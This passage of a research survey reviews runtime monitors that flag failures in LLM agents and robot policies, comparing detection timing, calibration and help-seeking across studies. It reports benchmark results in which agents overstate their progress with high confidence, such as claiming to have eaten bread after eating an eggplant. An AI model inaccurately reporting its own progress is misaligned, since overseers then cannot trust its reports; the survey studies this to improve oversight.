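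Two older methods caught at least 81% of failures on three of the four benchmarks, but no older method had an average lead above 0.12. A high detection rate therefore does not show that a method's warnings are useful unless the study also reports when the alarms came.

In one failed run, a customer-service agent trying to restore picture messaging on a phone kept repeating repairs without changing the phone's network mode from 2G. The alarm went off at step 13 of 20, in time to stop the last repairs. The outcome labels given to the alarm model didn't identify the wrong action, so the researchers had to work out the cause from the log.

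Huang and colleagues have not tested the model on unseen tasks or agents, so it may have partly learned which tasks and agents tend to fail.

Some mistakes also don't affect the outcome. Huang and colleagues checked 265 successful retail runs against five rules and found violations in 21, such as changing an order whose status no longer allowed it. A perfect predictor of failure would raise no alarm on those runs because they succeeded.

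### Alarms trained only on healthy runs

Dubey trains the monitor in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* on healthy runs, so it needs no examples of failure. The monitor learns to predict measurements of the agent's next step, such as its wording, token probabilities and tool use. It adds up unusually large prediction errors in a cumulative sum (CUSUM), and Dubey sets the threshold so that about 5% of healthy runs trigger an alarm.

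The monitor works best on faults that visibly change the agent's behavior. Across nine sets of runs with real tools, it caught 48% to 100% of planted loops, but at most 20% of cases where the agent received the wrong document. It also has to be recalibrated for each model. A version calibrated on Qwen2.5-7B raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs by Llama 3.1-8B. Recalibration raised its AUROC from 0.53 to 0.89.

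Dubey also tested the monitor on AFTraj-2K. Its AUROC was 0.745, but with the 5% threshold it caught only 4.8% of failures, mainly because a CUSUM needs time to build up evidence and 61% of the failed runs ended within three steps of the mistake. Among the few that continued for at least nine steps, it caught 51%.

Simple checks did better where Dubey could write them. One compared the total in an agent's answer with a total recalculated from the tool results. It caught 60% of failures with no false alarms on 63 successful runs, while the monitor caught 54% with a 17% false-alarm rate. This check can run only after the agent states a total. Another tests whether each tool result has a valid format, so it can flag a problem immediately. It caught 46% of planted data corruption, nearly always within one step, with no false alarms on 1,825 healthy runs.

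Dubey's repair experiment compared its method with a plain retry, a control that AgentForesight's experiment lacked. When a check failed, the software returned the agent to its last fact-gathering step and ran it again. This repaired 45% of failures, while a plain retry repaired 16%. Overall success rose from 52% to 73%.

### How surveys recommend measuring timing

Lin and colleagues argue that confidence at the final step comes too late to guide the agent, and recommend measuring how accurate the agent's confidence is at several checkpoints during the run. At each checkpoint, researchers group runs by stated confidence and compare each group's confidence with its success rate.

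Evaluators should report results separately for each checkpoint, because errors at different checkpoints can cancel out when pooled. For example, suppose runs with a stated confidence of 60% succeed 75% of the time at step 10 but 45% at step 40. With equal numbers of runs at both points, the pooled success rate is 60%, and the agent appears perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps and found that pooling had hidden overconfidence late in the runs.

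Stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Failed runs tend to be longer, so any alarm model should be compared with the same baseline.

Lin and colleagues propose deciding whether to interrupt an agent by estimating how much an intervention at a given step would improve the outcome. Vasudev and colleagues' formula makes a similar estimate for a whole set of runs.

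Oh and colleagues also want evaluations to measure more than whether an agent eventually fails. They found that only 4 of 44 agent benchmarks evaluate every turn. Without turn-level labels, researchers can test whether a signal predicts the outcome but not whether it responds to a particular mistake.

### Do the results conflict?

The negative results on confidence and the positive results on alarms are mostly answers to different questions:

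| Study | Question | What the signal uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues | Will the final answer be wrong? | The agent's own uncertainty, without training |
| Huang and colleagues | Will the run fail within a given number of steps? | Patterns learned from successful and failed runs |
| Zhang and colleagues | Has a decisive mistake already happened? | Patterns learned from labeled mistakes |
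| Dubey | Has the run stopped looking normal? | Patterns learned from healthy runs |

AgentForesight can correctly flag a mistake already in the log even if nobody could have predicted the outcome ten steps earlier. PrefixGuard comes closest to contradicting Li and colleagues, especially with an infinite horizon, when both try to predict eventual failure. But PrefixGuard learned from past runs on the same benchmarks, none of which consisted of the web-research questions on which confidence did worst. GLM-5.1's AUROC of 0.68 on BrowseComp suggests a separate reader can help on those questions too, though not enough for a reliable alarm.

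None of these studies tested whether an agent's confidence falls after it makes a mistake. AFTraj-2K's planted mistakes would suit such a test, because each has a matching run without the mistake. If confidence fell soon after the planted mistake but not at the same point in the original run, the drop would be a sign that the agent noticed the mistake, even if confidence predicted the run's outcome poorly. The test would also have to include the runs in which agents recovered from a planted mistake, which Zhang and colleagues discarded.

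## Robots and simulated embodied agents

Robot researchers measure how early a monitor detects a failure, as well as whether it does, because a robot arm keeps moving while the monitor works and can cause damage that nobody can undo. A coding agent's files, by contrast, stay as they are while a monitor reads the log. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that puts dishes in a cabinet and may drop one if a slightly bad grip goes undetected. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) adds that a robot's errors compound and that it meets situations unlike those it was trained on.

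Some physical mistakes are also easier to place in time than mistakes in software. A simulator can record the exact moment an object leaves the gripper, but a software log doesn't show when an agent misread a request. Other physical failures have no exact moment of failure. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLA-FAIL* that if a robot can retry a failed grasp, choosing one attempt as the point of failure is arbitrary.

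Many robot monitors track a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images, a written instruction and the robot's current position, and outputs its next movements. Developers build these models by further training a vision-language model on recorded robot demonstrations. *SAFE* (2025), which describes one such monitor, reports that these models succeed on 80% to 90% of familiar tasks but only 30% to 60% of new ones.

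### How robot monitors define detection time

*Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) defines detection time as the first moment a monitor's score crosses a threshold. If the score never crosses it, the detection time is infinite.

Their own score measures how far the robot has fallen behind schedule. They recorded the internal activations of a model called π0.5 on 300 successful demonstrations and labeled each moment with the fraction of the demonstration remaining. They then trained a probe, which is a linear formula, to estimate that fraction from the activations. During a live run, the score is the probe's estimate minus the fraction that would remain after the same elapsed time in a demonstration of average length.

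Suppose the average length is 100 steps and the threshold is 0.2. At step 60, 40% of the task should remain. If the robot drops its object and the probe's estimate jumps to 90%, the score is 0.5 and the alarm goes off immediately. If the robot freezes instead, the estimate stays at 40% while the expected share falls by one point per step, so the method can't raise the alarm until the gap reaches 0.2, 20 steps later.

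The expected share falls below zero when a run lasts longer than average. After step 120 in this example, the alarm goes off even if the probe estimates that nothing remains to be done. Bhardwaj and colleagues count a run as failed if the robot hasn't succeeded by the time limit, so a plain timer, which they didn't include among their baselines, might catch some failures too.

They compared monitors on 600 simulated runs, half of which failed. Their mean detection time covers only the failed runs in which an alarm went off, which biases it in the usual way. The table compares their probe with two versions of SAFE and with Robometer, a separate model that estimates progress from video. The middle columns use a threshold that 5% of successful runs would cross. The last column is estimated from the share of failures that each monitor had caught by each quarter of the run. Times are fractions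 of the run.

| Monitor | Caught by halfway | Caught by the end | Published mean detection time | Mean if misses count as the end of the run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE-LSTM | 37% | 72% | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 34% | 72% | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Progress probe | 19% | 64% | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Robometer | 8% | 33% | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| SAFE-MLP | 8% | 77% | 0.75 | 0.78 |

Robometer without fine-tuning missed two-thirds of the failures, and it ranks last in detection speed when those misses are counted. The published mean leaves them out, which makes Robometer look faster than SAFE-MLP.

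All these times are measured from the start of the run, so they aren't detection latencies. Bhardwaj and colleagues marked by hand when each failed run went wrong, but they used those labels only to test whether the score separates failing moments from normal ones. That test gave an AUROC of 0.788, compared with 0.909 for separating failed runs from successful ones.

They also ran 120 trials on a real robot arm, with tasks such as stacking blocks and pouring coffee beans. They report an average AUROC of 0.78 for individual moments, but their six task scores average 0.72. The score for pouring beans, 0.26, may be a misprint for 0.62, which would bring the average to 0.78. The individual scores are uncertain because each task had only 20 runs.

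### Labeling whole runs or single moments

SAFE learns from labels that give only the outcome of each run, so its training treats every moment of a failed run as failing. In one simulated run, the robot drops a pot partway through, and even the moments when it was carrying the pot properly count as failing. These labels take little work to produce because each run needs only one. The real-arm experiments used 780 runs of 13 tasks, half successful and half failed.

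A small neural network turns the robot model's activations into a failure score. The researchers use successful runs to set an alarm threshold that changes during a run, so that no more than a chosen share of new successful runs should trigger an alarm. SAFE-MLP scores each moment separately and adds up the results, while SAFE-LSTM keeps a memory of earlier moments. On simulated tasks left out of training, their average AUROCs for whole runs were 0.78 and 0.77, compared with 0.74 for the best older method.

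When calculating detection time, SAFE treats a missed failure as detected at the end of the run, which avoids the bias in the published means above. The researchers plotted average detection time against accuracy and marked when a person judged that the failures had happened. They conclude that SAFE can raise accurate alarms early in a run, possibly before the failure.

If SAFE raises an alarm before the pot falls, it may have detected a loosening grip. But its training also raised the scores for the opening moments of failed runs, so the alarm could instead be only a forecast of failure, based on a scene in which the robot tends to fail.

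In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) labeled individual moments instead. They collected 500 simulated runs for each of three robot models and marked, frame by frame, when the robot first clearly went off course. If it recovered and completed the task, they also marked the recovery. A missed grasp followed by a good one is therefore labeled as a short failure inside a successful run. SAFE-MLP can't represent a temporary failure like this because its running total never goes down.

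FailureSpot needs few of these labels for training. Its network first learns, without human labels, from signs of unusual movement, such as consecutive plans that disagree. The researchers then label the runs on which the network is least certain. They limited this labeling to 15% of the runs available for training, but they describe that limit in two ways, so it could be anywhere from 13 to 23 runs.

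The table gives the AUROC for separating failing moments from normal ones on new tasks:

| Robot model | SAFE-MLP | SAFE-LSTM | FailureSpot-MLP | FailureSpot-LSTM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0 | 0.766 | 0.700 | 0.905 | 0.843 |
| π0-FAST | 0.819 | 0.652 | 0.858 | 0.844 |
| OpenVLA | 0.647 | 0.677 | 0.630 | 0.665 |

Labels for individual moments helped a great deal with π0 and a little with π0-FAST. With OpenVLA, SAFE-LSTM did slightly better than either version of FailureSpot. The comparison is also harder on SAFE than its own tests were, because FailureSpot trained both methods on three of the benchmark's ten tasks, while SAFE used seven for training.

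The human labels matter because unusual movement is an unreliable sign of failure. After only the first stage of training, FailureSpot-MLP had an AUROC of 0.307 on new tasks with π0, so it tended to rank failing moments as safer than normal ones. This is probably because π0 often fails by repeating the same unsuccessful grasp, which produces smooth and consistent plans.

The evidence that FailureSpot's alarms are well timed is weaker. At its most accurate setting, the average alarm came slightly before the average onset of failure. But the two averages can be close even if the individual alarms are badly timed. Suppose two failures both begin at step 50, and the alarms come at steps 10 and 80. The average alarm is at step 45, only 5 steps before the failures began, although one alarm came 40 steps early and the other 30 steps late. Since the researchers labeled the onset of every failure,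 they could report the delay for each run.

Park and colleagues offer a compromise that needs no labels for individual moments. Their method assumes that the worst moment of a failed run should score higher than the worst moment of a successful one. It also treats the sharpest rise in the score as the likely onset of failure and trains the network to give higher scores after that point than before it. On new tasks with OpenVLA, the method reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of failed and successful runs classified correctly) of 83%, compared with 78% for SAFE-MLP.

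### Early signals and accurate signals

Seligmann and colleagues combine two signals that need no examples of failure. One measures how far the model's activations are from those on its training data. This signal can react immediately, but an unfamiliar scene doesn't always lead to failure.

The other signal measures whether the robot keeps changing its plan. The model plans many movements at a time, but the robot carries out only the first few before the model plans again, so consecutive plans overlap. If the overlapping parts differ, the robot may have lost track of the task. Robots also change plans for good reasons, so the researchers smooth this signal heavily, giving each new comparison a weight of 10%. After a sudden, lasting change, the smoothed signal takes seven comparisons to move halfway to its new level.

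VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either signal crosses its threshold. The researchers tested it on six real tasks, with about 80 runs of each robot model per task, and in a large simulation. Accuracy in the table is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if the monitor ranks every failed run above every successful one. For the timing score, the researchers calculate the mean detection time at many thresholds, treating missed failures as detected at the end of the run, and combine the results across levels of precision. The score ranges from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

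| Signal, in simulation | X-VLA accuracy | X-VLA timing | π0.5 accuracy | π0.5 timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfamiliar activations | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Changing plans | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Either one (VLA-FAIL) | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| STAC, an older method | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

With X-VLA, the activation signal is earlier and the plan signal is more accurate, while VLA-FAIL gets most of both advantages. STAC has almost perfect accuracy but the worst timing, so it would rank first in a study that reported only accuracy. With π0.5, there is no such trade-off because the activation signal is worse than the plan signal in both timing and accuracy.

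This timing score doesn't require anyone to decide when a failure began, which is useful when robots retry. But it can't distinguish a slow monitor from a late mistake. If the robot drops a cup 80% of the way through a run, a monitor that reacts instantly still gets a detection time of 0.8.

### When agents judge their own progress

The monitors described so far are separate from the model's own judgment of its work. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested that judgment directly on 100 household tasks in a simulator, using eight general-purpose models: GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The tasks ranged from waving to chores with several parts, and agents had 2 to 15 rounds to complete them.

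In each round, the agent received one image from its own viewpoint and a written record of its posture, what it was holding and which objects it could see. It also reported on its own performance throughout the task:

| When | What the agent reported |
| --- | --- |
| Before the run | Which requirements it expected to meet |
| In each round | Which requirements it had met so far, whether its last action had brought progress, no change or a regression, and which requirements it now expected to meet |
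| After the run | Which requirements it had met |

The agent gave a confidence level with every report. The researchers checked the reports against the simulator's records and counted a list of requirements as correct only if it matched exactly.

The simulator could also disturb the run in 17 ways. For example, a door might not open, a movement might stop halfway, an object might slip from the agent's hand, or the lights might come back on. The agent received no error message, but most disturbances were visible in its next observation. About half of the 800 runs had no disturbance, and runs averaged 0.92 disturbances overall.

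Late in their runs, all eight models overestimated how much they had completed, by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points. Progress becomes harder to judge during a run, so the models didn't necessarily become less careful. Early on, an agent that reports no completed requirements is usually right, but later it has to check both whether its new actions worked and whether its earlier results still hold.

Models often reported progress when nothing relevant had changed. In one run, an agent that was supposed to eat bread picked up an eggplant and ate it, reporting progress with 99% and then 96% confidence. Acting on the wrong object accounted for 71% of GPT-6 Luna's false reports of progress. GPT-6.1 Terra more often handled the right object but didn't meet the task's conditions, which accounted for 54% of its false reports. GPT-6.1 Sol assigned these causes, although it was also one of the models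 tested.

Models also missed lost progress. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had to clean a stain with a mop and then sit down:

| Step | What happened | What the agent reported | Correct report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 | It picked up the mop | Progress, 99% confident | Progress |
| 14 | The mop fell from its hand, and the stain remained | No change, 99% confident | Regression |

At step 14, the agent recognized that the mopping had failed and that it wasn't sitting down yet. It didn't notice that it no longer had the mop, which was why the mopping had failed. An agent in this position might try again without it. A study that counted any sign of trouble as recognition would record no delay here, even though the agent had missed the problem it needed to fix.

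In another run, a piece of bread fell to the floor. The agent saw that its hand was empty and concluded with 88% confidence that it had made progress by eating the bread, although the bread was visible on the floor and the agent's hunger level hadn't changed.

Agents changed their forecast of the final result from one report to the next only 12.5% of the time. This low rate doesn't necessarily mean they were stubborn, because a run with ten reports has only nine chances to change, and a single revision would give a rate of 11%. Revisions raised the accuracy of the forecasts by 36 to 59 points. Of the unchanged forecasts, 91% predicted complete success, which is more worrying because the models generally overestimated what they had achieved even after the run.

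When an agent revised its forecast after a false report of progress, its estimate of final completion rose by 31 points on average, while the forecast's accuracy fell by 27 points. Otherwise, forecasts became more accurate as runs went on. Similarly, research agents' confidence becomes informative only near the end of a run.

### Expected calibration error

Yang and colleagues measure how well confidence matches accuracy with expected calibration error (ECE). They sort reports into ten groups by confidence, from 0–10% up to 90–100%, and calculate

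ECE = Σ *p* × |accuracy − average confidence|

where *p* is the group's share of all reports, weighted so that every task counts equally. For example, suppose an agent makes 60 reports with 95% confidence and gets 75% of them right, and 40 reports with 65% confidence and gets 60% right. The ECE is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5 = 14 percentage points.

For reports on the effect of the latest action, the ECE ranged from 5.6 points for GPT-6.1 Terra to 30.3 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In most cases, the models were too confident.

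A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right reports from wrong ones. Yang and colleagues rescaled each model's confidence using its results on other tasks, which lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's ECE on these reports from 20.4 points to 0.03. But the rescaled values all fell into one group, so the low ECE shows only that their average matched the model's overall accuracy. Within a run, Gemini's original confidence separated right reports from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.50).

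For GPT-6.1 Terra, the same AUROC was 0.82. Yang and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each run and then averaged the results, so differences in difficulty between tasks can't inflate it. A drop in Terra's confidence would therefore be a reasonable trigger for looking at the scene again.

*EmbodiedMonitor* scores each report at the step where the agent made it but doesn't report detection latency. Researchers could calculate latency from those scores for some disturbances. Suppose a task requires the lights to stay off, and the simulator turns them back on at step 6. If the agent still lists this requirement as met at steps 6, 7 and 8 but not at step 9, the latency is three steps. If the run ends before the agent notices, the disturbance counts as a permanent miss.

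The dropped mop is a more difficult case. Holding the mop is preparation for the task rather than a final requirement, so it doesn't appear in the agent's list of what it has completed. Only the report on the latest action at step 14 could show the loss. If nothing else happens at step 15, "no change" is the correct report whether or not the agent has noticed that the mop is gone. Researchers would have to look for another sign that the agent noticed, such as turning back to pick up the mop.

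### Asking a person for help

In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) simulated a robot arm that had just failed at a task. The robot had to choose between fixing the problem based on its own diagnosis and asking a person about the cause.

The right repair costs 1 unit, and a wrong repair adds another 10. A question costs 3, and the person gives the right cause 80% of the time, an unhelpful answer 15% of the time and a wrong cause 5% of the time. If *p* is the chance that the robot's own diagnosis is right, the expected costs are

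- acting: 11 − 10*p*
- asking: 6 − 1.5*p*

Asking is therefore better if *p* is below 0.59. If the penalty for a question is only 1 unit, the threshold rises to 0.82, and if it is 10, the robot should never ask.

Six open vision-language models, with 7 to 16 billion parameters, did not follow this rule. Pathak and Krishna varied the cost of a question fourfold, but the models did not adjust how often they asked accordingly. When the models diagnosed failures from camera images, they did no better than always guessing the most common cause. Moving the option "cannot be determined" from the end of the answer list to the beginning could cut its use from at least 78% to at most 6%, so a refusal to diagnose often reflected answer order rather than doubt.

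Asking the simulated person a question greatly helped the four models with usable data. After one answer, they identified the cause 70% to 81% of the time, about as reliable as the simulated person. That person was a script that was given the cause and ignored the wording of the question, so the study doesn't show whether the models can ask good questions.

The robot could sometimes avoid asking by checking its own sensors. When an object slipped out of the gripper, classifiers identified the cause about 55% of the time from images and 99% of the time from force measurements. Four of the six models diagnosed failures better than the simple guess when they received the force measurements as text. Checking sensors first is similar to an agent opening a file on fiscal quarters before asking the user about them.

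The robot in this study asks only after it has failed, and the formula has no separate penalty for waiting. If waiting for an answer added a penalty of 2 units, for example because a spill was spreading, the threshold would fall from 0.59 to 0.35.

*Assistron* (2026) has the robot ask for help before anything goes wrong. The robot moves toward an object by itself, then hands control to a person just before physical contact, when imprecise movements matter most. The person has to steer this part of every task with a joystick, even when the robot might have completed the task alone.

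A robot that asks for help too often burdens its operator, while one that asks late can be stopped for longer or fail in a way that nobody can fix. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to decide when to ask, using records of when past help had been useful and how well the robot had progressed alone. In simulations and a user study, the trained robot made fewer unnecessary requests and gave beginners more support without making experts perform worse.

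### What depends on a physical clock

A monitor's computing time can be ignored for many software tasks, but not for robots. Park and colleagues' detector took 0.001 seconds per step, while a vision-language model that watched the robot through its cameras took 2.3 seconds. In Seligmann and colleagues' tests, π0.5 took 0.077 seconds to plan the robot's next movements. The two studies used different hardware, but at these speeds a robot could make about 30 new plans before the vision-language model finished judging one step. A monitor for a coding agent could take 2.3 seconds between commands without letting the agent do any further damage.

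Evaluations should therefore report a robot's detection delay in seconds from the mistake to the alarm, including the time the monitor takes to compute its score. Reporting the delay as a fraction of the run is as misleading for robots as for software agents, because the fraction changes with the time limit even if the monitor is equally fast.

A software agent waiting for help can do other work until the answer comes, as in Wang and colleagues' model of agents that share one busy person. A robot holding a slipping plate can't put the problem aside. It needs a safe position to wait in, and it may have to ask earlier to have time to reach one.

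Yang and colleagues' method would also work for software. Researchers could ask an agent after each step which requirements it has met, then compare its answers with the actual state of its files. Software agents can lose completed work too, for example when a later edit breaks a feature that had passed its tests. The comparison would show how many steps they take to notice.

Monitors that read a model's activations are harder to transfer because they require access to the model's internals, which companies usually don't have when they use a proprietary model through an online service. Mistakes in software can also leave fewer immediate signs than dropping an object does.
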